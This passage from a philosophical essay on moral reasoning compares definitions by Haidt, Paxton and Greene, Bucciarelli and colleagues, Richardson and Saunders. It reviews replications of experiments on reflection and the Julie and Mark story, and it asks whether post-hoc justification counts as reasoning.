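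This is close to what Paxton and Greene describe, since they allow particular judgements to count as commitments. But Campbell and Kumar give feelings a larger role. In their account, the fast process supplies the first responses, determines which differences matter and makes the inconsistency unpleasant. Haidt could fairly say that his own model explains the mother's change of heart, because Marius's question made her picture something, which gave her a new intuition.

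Haidt's description leaves out that the picture worked only because the cases were alike. Suppose the mother had replied that the imagined family in Oslo had no children of their own to protect, and that this was why they ought to hide Marius. His question would then have been a weaker argument about Jan, though the thought of Marius's arrest would have been just as painful. If her judgement about Jan depended on whether that reply was available, she was reasoning from one case to the other. If she would have changed her mind even with that reply available, Marius had simply made her feel sorry for Jan. The story does not show which happened, and many real arguments probably involve some of both.

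The mother could also have become consistent by accepting that the Oslo family ought to give up her son. Whether she saw an inconsistency depended on whom she was prepared to compare with Marius. Paulo points out that Jan was a fellow Norwegian and so one of her own people. A family who saw the man at their door as an outsider might have treated that as the relevant difference and felt no inconsistency. Paulo thinks the model is largely correct for similar cases but covers only a limited range of moral problems, because people also have to reason when their judgements don't conflict.

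### Two objections

Paxton and Greene also claim, in a line Harman quotes, that people reject judgements based on their own intuitions "when those judgments appear to be unprincipled". Harman disagrees. He says that people typically invent their reasons on the spot, and that if a reason turns out to be inadequate they produce another. They do not usually abandon a judgement because they cannot justify it. The reader who moves from birth defects to emotional harm and then to something else is behaving as Harman would expect.

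If Harman is right about people, moral reasoning is rare. That would not refute the definition, which only specifies what moral reasoning is, but it would make the definition harder to use against Haidt, who already thinks people seldom reason their way out of an intuition.

A better reply is that each new reason commits the person to something, as the reader found when she appealed to the gamble with the siblings' relationship, and an opponent can test the reason against further cases. Singer's crowd round the pond is one such test. A person can keep inventing differences for a long time, but they tend to become less plausible, and some will commit her to conclusions she likes even less than the one she is avoiding. This reply depends on somebody applying the tests, however, and a person thinking alone can stop at the first difference that suits her.

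Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, concede part of Harman's point. They admit that reasoning from principles, where a person applies a general rule to a case, lends itself to rationalisation. She can read a principle strictly when she disapproves of something and loosely when she wants to do it, or pick whichever of several principles gives the answer she wants. They distinguish this from reasoning between cases. In their example, someone who thinks it wrong to support cruelty to dogs hears from a friend that factory farms treat pigs cruelly. She says that dogs are very intelligent, and the friend tells her a story about an equally intelligent pig. Comparing cases seems to leave less room for convenient interpretation than applying a general rule about cruelty. But she can still say that dogs are companions and pigs are not, and then they have to argue about whether that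 matters.

Kumar and May also think critics expect arguments to work too fast. They describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas congregation known for picketing military funerals and denouncing gay people. She argued with strangers on Twitter for years, became friends with some of them, and left the church in 2012. She says she could take in the inconsistencies in her beliefs only because these people were kind to her, but that she might never have changed her views without the arguments.

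Her story shows why a ten-minute experiment could miss the effect of an argument, but it is weak evidence that arguments changed her mind. She made friends and heard arguments over the same years, and her statement that the arguments were necessary is her own explanation of why she changed her mind, the kind Haidt tells us not to trust.

Harman also argues that almost everyone has some inconsistent beliefs, and that a person who finds an inconsistency is not obliged to resolve it immediately. One of his examples is the liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "this sentence is false". People can keep their ordinary beliefs about truth even though philosophers have not solved the paradox. Another example comes from the nineteenth century, when the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated an age for the Earth that seemed much too short for evolution by natural selection. A biologist who went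 on believing in both physics and evolution was behaving sensibly, and Kelvin's figure later turned out to be far too low. A person who is sure that incest is wrong, and equally sure of her principle about private acts, might likewise keep both beliefs and wait.

Paulo nevertheless gives reasons to care about inconsistency. If two moral beliefs formally contradict each other, at least one of them is false. People also want to think of themselves as having integrity, and others have trouble trusting someone whose moral reactions they cannot predict. None of these reasons requires a person to resolve every conflict at once, so Harman's point still holds. But it is hard to use against Paxton and Greene's definition, because someone who notices a conflict and deliberately leaves it unresolved has still evaluated her judgement.

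The other objection is that the definition excludes much of what people who study reasoning call reasoning. Suppose a health official has no view on compulsory measles vaccination. She starts from the principle that policy should minimise harm, looks up the figures and concludes that schools should require it. This is a clear case of moral reasoning, yet she had no judgement to test when she began. Saunders makes this objection to all accounts that define moral reasoning as thinking about one's own moral judgements, because they omit using those judgements to reach a new one.

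Paxton and Greene could answer that the official does have a judgement in view, that schools should require the vaccine, and that working out what her principle implies is a way of checking whether the two fit. This stretches the word "evaluates", though not absurdly. But the answer doesn't cover someone who weighs several considerations to see which is strongest, since all of them may be consistent with either conclusion. A daughter deciding whether to move home to look after her father may accept both that she owes him care and that she owes her own children stability. She can't work out how much each duty counts by testing for consistency.

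It seems best to treat the definition as describing one important kind of moral reasoning. Singling out this kind is useful in the dispute with Haidt because a person who tests a judgement against her other commitments can find that she has to give it up.

### Whether such arguments change people's minds

The most directly relevant experiment is the second in Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene's 2012 paper, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, which used the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read the story and then an argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some read a strong argument, that people feel disgust at incest because the feeling protected their ancestors from having children with birth defects, so the disgust is no guide when the couple used contraception. Others read a weak argument, that making love is good because it puts more love into the world. Within each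 group, some participants could answer immediately and the rest had to wait two minutes.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested whether the two factors interacted, and found that the strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had time to deliberate. This is the result to expect if people use the time to think about what they have read. If waiting merely calmed them down, it should have made them more lenient whichever argument they had read.

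In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Herec and colleagues (2022) report repeating the experiment twice with much larger samples of Czech students, fixing their plans in advance. Both attempts used the same kind of story and the same two-minute interval.

| Study | Participants | Did the strong argument persuade more? | Did this depend on time to deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (2012) | Fewer than in either replication | Yes, after two minutes | Yes |
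| First Czech replication | 347 | No | No |
| Second Czech replication | 717 | Yes, but the effect was very small | No |

Herec and colleagues conclude that the interaction either does not exist or depends on the setting or the participants. It looks more likely that it does not exist, because two larger studies failed to find it and nobody has identified a feature of Czech students that would explain the failure. The second replication did find that people respond slightly to the quality of an argument, which partly supports Paxton and Greene. But the students responded no more when they had time to think, and the original result was interesting mainly because it seemed to show that reflection makes people more responsive to the quality of an argument.

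The experiment was also an imperfect test of Paxton and Greene's definition. The strong argument gave people a reason to distrust their disgust, but did not point to any principle they held that their verdict contradicted. A participant might have changed her mind without checking her judgement against any of her moral commitments. A closer test would have first asked people whether harmless private acts are permissible, and then reminded them of their answer.

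The first experiment in the 2012 paper has fared no better. Paxton, Ungar and Greene had some participants judge moral dilemmas after taking the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short mathematical puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Those participants gave more utilitarian answers, which favour whatever produces the best overall result. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications of the paper. In the one it describes in detail, the puzzles did not make people more utilitarian. Even a successful replication would have been weak evidence about consistency, because a person can arrive at a utilitarian answer without comparing it with anything.

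Kumar and May have better evidence for moral reasoning than the Julie and Mark experiment, which they also cite. In a study by Horne, Powell and Hummel, participants tended to agree strongly that, when lives are at stake, one should always do whatever saves the most. After reading about a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save five, they were less confident of this principle. This is very nearly what Paxton and Greene describe, since the participants seem to have noticed that the principle conflicted with their judgement about the case and revised their view.

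But they revised the principle and kept the intuition, which is compatible with Haidt's view. Philosophers also often revise principles to fit their intuitions, and Paulo notes that some speak of the "primacy" of cases over general principles. Evidence of people keeping a principle and giving up a strong intuition that conflicts with it would bear more directly on the dispute with Haidt.

In one study of behaviour, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned students in an ethics class to study either an argument against eating factory-farmed meat or one in favour of giving to charity, and then tracked what they bought in the dining hall with meal vouchers. Students who studied the meat argument bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks, and Kumar and May report that the same researchers have replicated the study. The meat argument rested on the principle that causing pain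 is wrong without a good enough reason, which most students presumably held already. The finding could mean that they noticed a conflict between that principle and what they ate, or only that the reading left them with an unpleasant picture of a factory farm.

Campbell and Kumar support their account of reasoning between cases with experiments using dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one dilemma, a person can pull a switch that diverts the trolley from five people towards one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch and condemn pushing the man. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two cases alike, because they then judged pulling the switch more harshly. Campbell and Kumar think these people saw no relevant difference between the cases and brought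 the second judgement into line with the first.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, are unconvinced by the evidence for consistency reasoning. None of the three papers that Campbell and Kumar cite set out to study it, and other psychologists have explained the results differently, for example by suggesting that the first case draws attention to a causal structure that people then read into the second. The effect is also small. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, judging the pushing case first moved ratings of the switch case by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Kumar and Campbell want consistency reasoning to explain much larger changes, such as a person ceasing to believe that slavery is just.

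A further difficulty is that the two cases differ in the same ways whichever one a person reads first. Whether she rates them differently should therefore depend on whether she thinks physical contact matters, and not on the order. Someone who fully tested her judgements against each other, and could go back and change her first answer, would give the same ratings in either order. So an order effect is at best a sign that people have started such a test and not finished it.

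Changes in whole societies are harder still to interpret. Kumar and May suggest that many straight people came to accept gay people by reasoning that if there is nothing wrong with a gay friend or relative, there is nothing wrong with gay strangers who are like him. They cite a large study in which measured bias against gay people fell by about a third in a decade. But they also say that some people make an exception for the one gay person they know, as Harman would predict, and nobody has measured how many people did which. Others may simply have got used to gay people, rather than reasoning their way to acceptance.

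Another approach is to test whether people who reflect more also judge differently. In *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) gave American adults the same kind of puzzles that Paxton, Ungar and Greene had used. They also asked them which acts were wrong in themselves, whatever society thinks of them. Some of the acts harmed others, such as fraud and theft. Others broke a social norm without harming anyone, such as wearing pyjamas to work or having consensual sex with an adult sibling. People who did well on the puzzles were more likely to reserve this kind of condemnation for the harmful acts. The paper reports that differences in politics, age, gender, education, sexual conservatism and reliance on gut feelings did not fully account for the result.

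We would expect this if reflective people compare their disgust at incest with a principle about harm and side with the principle. But the puzzles measure a lasting tendency to question one's first answer, and the study includes no observation of anyone questioning a moral judgement. Reflective people may have had milder reactions to incest in the first place.

An experiment that asks people to think about their reasons can avoid this problem. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes one published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Thinking about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas made people more sensitive to moral norms, meaning that their choices depended more on whether a moral rule applied. It did not make them more sensitive to consequences or change how willing they were to act rather than do nothing.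 This conflicts with the view behind the first 2012 experiment, that reflection makes people more utilitarian. It fits Paxton and Greene's definition fairly well, since a rule that a person accepts is one of her moral commitments, and thinking about reasons may remind her of it. But a person who expects to need a reason may also choose what a familiar rule supports because that is easiest to defend.

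## Other definitions, and how to choose among them

Haidt's definition and Paxton and Greene's both exclude unconscious processes. In *The psychology of moral reasoning*, Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008) count a mental process as reasoning, whether or not it is conscious, if it systematically "constructs or evaluates implications" from premises. Moral reasoning is then reasoning from premises about what people may, should or should not do (deontic propositions). Rules about table manners and table tennis are deontic too, and Bucciarelli and colleagues think no simple test separates the moral ones from the rest. They therefore doubt that the mind has a special mechanism for morality.

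On this account, an intuition is reasoning from premises the person is unaware of to a conclusion she is aware of. They compare it to recognizing at once that a piece of piano music is by Debussy, without being able to say how. In conscious reasoning, the person is also aware of the premises, and they think this lets people solve problems that intuition cannot. In one of their puzzles, everyone is prejudiced against prejudiced people, and Anne is prejudiced against Beth. It follows that Chuck is prejudiced against Di, although it seems not to, since the premises don't mention either of them. Because Anne is prejudiced, everyone is prejudiced against her, including Di. That makes Di prejudiced, so everyone is prejudiced against Di, including Chuck. To work this out, a person has to hold one conclusion in mind while drawing the next.

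Other definitions are closer to Paxton and Greene's. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and her co-author Cordelia Fine, in a passage Saunders quotes, describe moral reasoning as "a capacity for reflective shaping and endorsement of moral judgments". Jillian Craigie, also a philosopher, describes effortful reflection on one's own thinking, which can endorse or overturn a moral intuition. Neither account requires comparing a judgement with one's other moral commitments. A man who realises that he condemned a colleague only because he had slept badly, and takes it back, has corrected his judgement by reflection, even if he found no conflict among his moral views.

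Henry Richardson's entry on moral reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes standards of good thinking in its definition. He takes reasoning to be active or explicit thinking, conducted responsibly, in which a person "attempts to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question", guided by what she takes her reasons to be and by whatever rationality requires. His example is a student in occupied Paris who asked the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French forces in England. The student had a definite question and had paused over it, but Richardson says this doesn't establish that he was reasoning about it. He also had to be trying to answer it well. He could try and still reason badly, since Richardson accepts that people often fall short of the norms of good thinking. The entry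 is mostly about people deciding what to do, but its definition also fits someone deciding what to think of Julie and Mark.

In a line Saunders quotes, Gilbert Harman, Kelby Mason and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong write that whether something is an episode of moral reasoning "depends partly on which [psychological] processes get called moral ...". Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, explains why the boundary is hard to draw. People acquire some beliefs directly from what they see and hear, possibly through unconscious computation. Harman finds it difficult to tell such computation from unconscious reasoning, and he thinks intuitions raise the same problem.

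### Six cases

The table applies each definition to the same six cases. It uses a loose reading of Haidt's definition, under which thinking done after a verdict can count as reasoning. Harman, Mason and Sinnott-Armstrong have no column because their point is about how to choose among the definitions.

| Case | Bucciarelli and colleagues | Haidt | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Kennett and Fine; Craigie | Paxton and Greene |
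|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instant recoil.** A reader finishes the story of Julie and Mark and at once it seems wrong | Yes, if it comes from premises | No | No | No | No |
| **Search for harms.** Her mind made up, she looks for some damage the siblings might have done | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| **Revision.** She sees that her verdict conflicts with her principle about private acts, and gives up the verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
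| **Applying a rule.** Pat takes a newspaper that has lain all day at her neighbour's door. An onlooker thinks, "That's stealing, and stealing is wrong," and condemns her | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| **Unconscious inference.** A bus passenger sees a man tread on a woman's foot and instantly condemns him for doing it on purpose, unaware that his downward glance gave her that idea | Yes | No | At most tacitly | No | No |
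| **Vivid story.** A friend who condemns the siblings hears them described at seventy, still close, and softens | Yes, if he infers something from it | No | No | No | No |

The only case everyone would call moral reasoning is the one where the reader gives up her verdict because it conflicts with her principle.

Bucciarelli and colleagues believe that every moral evaluation depends on an inference, so they would call the reader's recoil reasoning. But that is a theory about the mind and does not follow from their definition. They treat emotion as a separate system, so if the story merely made her feel sick, she has not reasoned even in their sense. It is doubtful whether the search for harms counts as reasoning for Kennett and Fine or for Craigie, because the reader endorses her verdict after reflection, but that reflection was never going to overturn it.

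The entries for the vivid story apply to the friend who hears it. Haidt would say that the teller is reasoning if he consciously chooses details that will change the friend's mind, while the friend simply has a new intuition. If the friend instead thinks, "So it did them no harm, and I only object to things that do harm," he has applied a principle of his own and most of the answers change, although an observer would see him soften in both cases.

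### How reasoning can be both pervasive and rare

Suppose a woman makes a hundred moral judgements in a month. Ninety come to her immediately, and she later defends thirty of those to other people without reconsidering them. She reaches eight by consciously applying a rule to a new case, and the last two by noticing an inconsistency in her views and changing her mind.

Bucciarelli and colleagues would find reasoning behind all hundred of the woman's judgements, assuming their theory of intuition is right. Haidt would find it in forty: the thirty she defends, the eight and the two. By Richardson's definition, she reasons in ten. Paxton and Greene, like Kennett, Fine and Craigie, would be sure of only two. One psychologist could therefore report that moral reasoning is behind every judgement, and another that it is behind one in fifty, without disagreeing about anything she did.

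Saunders finds this confusion in the published debate. Bucciarelli and colleagues and Haidt all say reasoning is pervasive and important in moral judgement. Bucciarelli and colleagues mean that inference produces each judgement, whereas Haidt means that people constantly exchange reasons and so change one another's intuitions. Theorists who say reasoning requires reflection on one's own judgements have to give it an occasional role, because people reflect this way less often than they infer or argue.

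The same numbers fit Haidt's own position: the woman reasons about forty of her judgements, but her reasoning produced only ten of them.

### What people still disagree about

Settling the definitions does not show whether real people resemble this woman. Haidt would expect fewer than 10% of judgements to come from conscious reasoning, and Bucciarelli and colleagues tried to show that philosophers are not the only people who make such judgements. They gave ten people at Princeton six short stories each and asked them to think aloud while deciding which of two characters deserved more praise or blame. In one story, Barnett sells guns without checking anyone's record. Martin buys one, goes home and fires it repeatedly, and his wife later dies of her wounds. The story does not say that Martin shot her, so participants had to infer this before comparing him with Barnett, who had made the shooting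 possible.

In 35 per cent of the answers, the participant talked through a series of thoughts before reaching a verdict. In 15 per cent, the verdict came immediately. In the remaining half, the participant gave a verdict and straight away added "because" and a reason, so the reason could have come to mind before or after the verdict. A separate group of eight who did not think aloud blamed or praised the same character just as often, so thinking aloud probably did not distort the verdicts much.

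This is reasonable evidence that ordinary people sometimes reason their way to a moral judgement, as Haidt also allows. It cannot show how often they do so in daily life, because the psychologists chose stories that required inferences, set no time limit and asked for a comparison, which is harder than reacting to a single act. Participants may also have favoured one character before they began to talk. Bucciarelli and colleagues concede that no protocol could refute someone determined to believe that an emotion always came first.

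Bucciarelli and colleagues did look for evidence about emotion, however. They gave 47 students in Turin forty one-sentence descriptions of good and bad acts and asked whether the emotional or the moral reaction came first. The students largely agreed that emotion came first for nineteen of the descriptions and moral evaluation for eight. When a woman lied to get an innocent person imprisoned, 41 of the 47 said they judged before they felt anything. In a second experiment, other students were quicker to say whether an act was right or wrong than how it made them feel if the act was one of the eight. For the nineteen, they were quicker to say how they felt. The researchers conclude that neither reaction always depends on the other. But the students took more than nine seconds on average to read a description and answer. Haidt's flashes of feeling occur within a quarter of a second, so the students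 could easily fail to notice them, and a measurement of this kind could easily fail to detect them.

Another open question is how much effort conscious moral reasoning takes. Many dual-process theorists assume that it takes a lot, which would be a reason to think people seldom do it. Mallon and Nichols, in *Dual processes and moral rules*, reply that reasoning from a rule one already knows need not be so demanding. The onlooker who sees Pat take the newspaper can conclude with little effort that Pat is stealing. The onlooker may be unable to say why stealing is wrong, but as Bucciarelli and colleagues point out, that does not mean the rule played no part in the judgement. Mallon and Nichols think that researchers have confused explaining a judgement with justifying it, and that nobody yet knows which processes dominate in ordinary moral life.

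The experiments described earlier show an effect of reflection that holds whichever of these definitions one prefers. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) compared people who thought about their reasons with people who answered intuitively and with people who thought about their intuitions. In three experiments, those who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to moral norms. The effect did not depend on how long people took, so what they thought about made a difference that time alone did not explain.

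### Saunders's diagnosis

Saunders thinks the confusion arises because most theorists pick a mental process, declare that it is moral reasoning, and then search the evidence to see whether it causes moral judgements. They offer little or no argument for their choice of process, though their conclusion depends on it. He traces this habit back to Hume, who defined reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood and then concluded that moral distinctions do not come from reason.

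Saunders partly exempts Paxton and Greene, since they revised Haidt's definition to fit experimental findings. But he doubts that this is enough, because a psychologist needs some idea of what moral reasoning is before deciding which findings should lead to a revision.

He also objects to the definitions themselves. He sees no reason for Haidt to limit moral reasoning to information about people, which leaves out animals and the environment, but Haidt could drop that limit and keep the rest of his theory.

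The more serious objection is that the reflective definitions leave out the use of existing judgements to reach new ones. The onlooker who condemns Pat, for example, uses her belief that stealing is wrong without examining it. Kennett, Fine and Craigie can't meet this objection by deleting a few words, because their accounts centre on examining one's own judgements. They could say that they are describing the part of moral reasoning that makes people responsible for their judgements. That would be a good reason to study this part, but it wouldn't make it the whole of moral reasoning.

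### The capacity proposal

Saunders proposes to begin with the capacity for moral reasoning, specified by what it enables people to do, rather than with a particular process. His model is the study of vision, in which scientists describe what sight enables people to do, such as seeing edges, colours and movement, and then discover the many processes that make this possible. He borrows the distinction between capacity and process from David Marr, a vision scientist who separated what a system computes, and why, from the steps it uses to compute it.

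Saunders gives a provisional list of what moral reasoning enables people to do. They can weigh considerations and reach an overall conclusion, apply a principle to a new situation, or decide whether to support a complicated policy. They can also assess an argument, ask whether one of their own judgements is correct, and change their minds about something like eating meat. They can reach conclusions other than verdicts on an act, such as that they were mistaken to think war always wrong, or that a war could be permissible under certain conditions. They may also find good reasons on both sides and reach no conclusion.

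A definition has to explain the items on this list. If moral reasoning is mainly two people trading intuitions and after-the-fact reasons, as Saunders reads Haidt, it is hard to see how someone reading a government report alone decides whether to support a policy. Haidt's model does include links for private reflection and reasoned judgement, which could help explain such a decision, but he considers these rare. Consistency testing explains how people question their own judgements, but leaves out much of the weighing. Saunders expects moral reasoning to involve several processes, as vision does. If he is right, some of the columns in the table describe parts of one capacity, and those definitions conflict only when one of them is presented as the whole.

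Saunders's diagnosis fits some of the accounts he criticizes better than others. Kennett and Fine call moral reasoning a capacity in the words he quotes, yet he still finds their account too narrow. A theorist can therefore stipulate a capacity as easily as a process, and Saunders's own specification needs checking for the same fault.

He says that moral reasoning enables us to think "consciously and deliberately about morality". He defends this by arguing that researchers ask what part reasoning plays in moral judgement because they want to separate reasoning from intuition and emotion. Since they contrast reasoning with quick and automatic processes, he thinks they must mean the conscious and deliberate kind.

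Bucciarelli and colleagues instead treat an intuition as one form of reasoning, so someone who accepts their definition will say that Saunders has excluded half the subject in advance. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, similarly object to definitions that require reasoning to be conscious. They define reasoning as forming new beliefs on the basis of old ones, and think the consciousness requirement favours the sentimentalists before anyone has looked at the evidence. Harman adds that most psychological research on reasoning concerns unconscious reasoning. He doubts that people are ever aware of reasoning itself, as opposed to some of its intermediate results.

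Saunders replies to Harman that a capacity can be conscious as a whole even if many of the processes behind it are not. For example, someone splitting a restaurant bill is aware of her goal and the subtotals, though she has no idea how her memory retrieves the answer to seven times eight.

This does not answer Bucciarelli and colleagues. The bus passenger who condemned the man for treading on a foot used what she saw to work out what he intended, then judged him by it. If we define moral reasoning only by what it enables people to do, she seems to have done some. To exclude her, Saunders has to add that the reasoning must be conscious, which is a condition on how she reached her verdict. He would not add such a condition to the capacity to read, one of his own comparisons, because a fluent reader is still reading when she takes in a word without consciously spelling it out.

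So Saunders also relies on a stipulation, though he is more open about it than the theorists he criticises. He gives a reason for the clause, calls it provisional, and grants in a note that Bucciarelli and colleagues may be quite right to call all these capacities reasoning. He prefers separate words because they prevent misunderstandings. That is a sensible reason for a convention, but another researcher could prevent them equally well by saying "conscious reasoning" when she means that.

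The capacity proposal also cannot settle how often people reason. Hardly anyone does long division in a normal week, though nearly everyone who has been to school can. Haidt can accept every item on Saunders's list and still argue that people rarely use these abilities to reach their own verdicts.

It seems better to choose a definition that suits the question and to state which one is being used. A psychologist who wants to know whether people can discover that they are wrong should look for something like Paxton and Greene's consistency testing, because people who only collect support for their view will not find out that it is wrong. A psychologist who wants to know whether snap verdicts depend on facts about intention or harm needs Bucciarelli and colleagues' wider definition, since the narrower ones don't count snap verdicts as reasoning at all.

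The rarity of conscious reasoning may not matter much for some questions. Saunders (2017), in *The Necessity of Moral Reasoning*, compares reasoning to changing a car's oil. An engine runs for a long time without an oil change, but eventually overheats and seizes up. He argues that people can likewise make moral judgements without reasoning, but need to reason from time to time if their judgements are to form a point of view that makes sense to themselves and others. Evidence that people often judge without conscious reasoning does not count against this claim.

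Saunders's own evidence comes from the classroom. When he presents students with the two trolley cases, most feel that their answers at least appear to conflict. Many look for a difference between the cases that would explain their answers, and others change one answer. Saunders admits that this evidence is anecdotal and that a discussion of ethics primes students to look for consistency. Students who change an answer are reasoning by any definition in the table, but those who look for a difference may be either finding out what they really think or defending two reactions they do not intend to give up.

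## Whether justification after the fact is reasoning

A student who judges the two trolley cases and only then looks for a difference between them is giving reasons after the fact, whether she is finding out what she thinks or defending what she has said. Psychologists call such reasons "post hoc", which can mean that the reasons came later than the verdict, that they had no part in causing it, or that the person offers them to defend it regardless of the truth. These can be called "late", "idle" and "partisan" reasons, respectively.

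Writers on the subject often treat idle, late and partisan grounds as the same thing. In a blog post, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe rationalisation as a mismatch between the grounds a person offers for a belief and its real causes, which makes the grounds idle. They add that she favours the conclusion in advance, which makes her grounds late, and that she is more concerned to justify it than to find out the truth, which makes them partisan. The reader who condemns Julie and Mark and tries one argument after another may fit all three descriptions, but other people fit only one or two.

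### Late, idle and partisan reasons

Reasons that come after a hunch can still affect the verdict. For example, a judge hears a dispute between a landlord and a shopkeeper. The landlord behaved shabbily, and the judge has a hunch that the shopkeeper should win. When she writes her opinion, she finds that the lease allowed what the landlord did and that the statute she had in mind covers only homes. Lawyers say that such an opinion "will not write", and she rules for the landlord. If she had found legal support for her hunch, her reasons would have come after it, but the verdict would still have depended on them, because she would have dropped it without them. She also would not have been simply arguing for the side she favored.

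Reasons can also make no difference to a judgment even when they come before it. A teacher compares a pupil's essay with a page on the internet, notices some shared phrases and concludes that he cheated. She considered the evidence before reaching her verdict, but she dislikes the boy and would have reached the same verdict if the essay had been entirely his own.

A nurse who senses that a colleague is bullying a patient may later wonder what made her think so. She decides it was his tone of voice, when it was the way he stood over the bed. Her explanation came after her judgment and played no part in it, but she isn't trying to defend a position and would gladly accept a correction.

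Finally, partisan reasons can affect what a person does. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a woman, Dana, whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it. She tells herself that a man who can't count out change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he has sold her wet papers. If she had seen somebody else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. But if she had thought of no excuse that was even slightly plausible, she might have handed the bill back.

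The psychologist Albert Bandura studied this kind of thinking as moral disengagement. People who want to do something that conflicts with their standards often persuade themselves beforehand that there is no conflict. They are arguing for a conclusion they already want, but the argument changes what they judge permissible and so what they do. Haidt's best-known examples concern strangers who have already acted, so there is less for the reasoning to change.

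### An argument that it is not reasoning

People who deny that post-hoc justification is reasoning usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Reasoning towards a judgement must help to produce or sustain that judgement.
2. Post-hoc justification neither produces nor sustains the judgement it defends.
3. So post-hoc justification is not reasoning towards that judgement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the second premise is true depends on what "post hoc" means. The premise is close to true by definition if "post hoc" means that the reasons have no effect on the judgment, but it is false of the judge if the term means only that the reasons come after the judgment. A psychologist who shows that people's reasons came after their judgments, and concludes that those people were not reasoning, has switched from the second meaning to the first.

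The first premise is open to doubt because people often reason about things they already believe. A mathematician may be sure of a theorem because a computer has checked the first billion cases. If she then finds a proof after a year's work, she has clearly been reasoning. A defender of the premise can answer that the proof now helps to sustain her belief, but some proofs don't do even that. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed hundreds of pages of symbolic logic to prove that one and one make two. If someone had found a mistake in the proof, Whitehead and Russell would have tried to repair it rather than doubted the sum.

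The premise still holds if we take Whitehead and Russell to have been reasoning towards the claim that certain axioms imply that one and one make two. Their belief in that implication did depend on the proof. Harman's distinction between an argument and a change in what someone believes helps here. Mercier and Sperber draw a similar distinction in *Why do humans reason?*, using Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as an example. Hardly anyone comes to believe in their own existence by hearing this argument, but people can see that the conclusion follows.

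Similarly, the reader who condemns the siblings drops the argument about birth defects when she sees that it fails. Her opinion of that argument depends on her thinking, though her opinion of the siblings may not. So she is reasoning about what would support her verdict, even if she is not reasoning towards it. The conclusion of the argument above allows for this, but people who shorten it to "post-hoc justification is not reasoning" claim more than the premises support.

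### How late reasons can matter

The weaker of the second premise's two claims is that post-hoc reasons never sustain a judgement. Suppose a man gives up meat because his girlfriend won't have it in the flat, and then decides that eating it is wrong. Over the next year he reads about slaughterhouses, mainly to win arguments with his brother. The girlfriend leaves, and he still thinks that eating meat is wrong, now because of what he has read. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this basis shifting: someone holds a belief on poor grounds, happens to find good ones, and comes to hold it because of them. They add that a philosopher who suspects herself of past bias may claim to have shifted basis so that she can keep her view almost unchanged, and that this claim is only sometimes reasonable. The man, too, may have kept his opinion only because he had got used to it.

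Reasons given after a judgement can affect other judgements too. Kumar and May point out that people often try to live up to the reasons they have given, especially to friends and family. Having told his brother that cruelty to animals is wrong, the man will find it awkward to defend bullfighting. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, agrees with Fine that conscious reasoning can make later reactions automatic. The first time the man thinks about bullfighting he has to work out that it is cruel, but after a few years it may simply strike him as cruel. The philosopher Hanno Sauer calls moral judgements formed this way "educated intuitions". A psychologist who tested the man then would find an instant verdict followed by a reason, and might wrongly conclude that reasoning had never contributed to the verdict.

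Bad reasons spread in the same way. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Dana later seeing a man called Julio keep extra change from a café. She remembers deciding that it was all right to keep hers, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that Julio may keep his. She has no stake in the answer and her inference is good, but it starts from a rationalisation.

These effects do not refute the second premise. The man's after-the-fact reasons about meat helped cause his verdict on bullfighting, not the judgement he first offered them to defend. The effects show that a justification can play no part in causing one judgement and still help cause a later one.

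A statement made after a judgment may also report a reason that led to it. The onlooker who instantly condemns Pat for taking the neighbour's newspaper may say a moment later that it was stealing. She had not put it to herself in those words before, but a rule against stealing may still have led her to the verdict. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons defend a view of this kind, and May draws on them to argue that a person can reason in accordance with a moral principle without having any belief that states it, much as people follow rules of logic they could not formulate.

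But a rule can fit someone's verdicts without having produced them. Most people judge that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and many can state the rule. Cushman and Greene, in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, describe a brain-imaging study of a region that people use when they deliberately apply abstract rules. If people were consciously using a rule to excuse those who merely allow harm, the region should have been most active in those who drew the sharpest distinction, but it was most active in those who drew the weakest. Cushman and Greene conclude that people need extra effort to condemn an omission, and that the distinction comes partly from an automatic tendency to see actions, more than omissions, as causes. This counts against a conscious rule but leaves room for an unconscious one, as Horgan and Timmons would want. It also shows that when a person can state a rule that matches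 her verdicts, that is poor evidence that she used it.

### Arguments meant for other people

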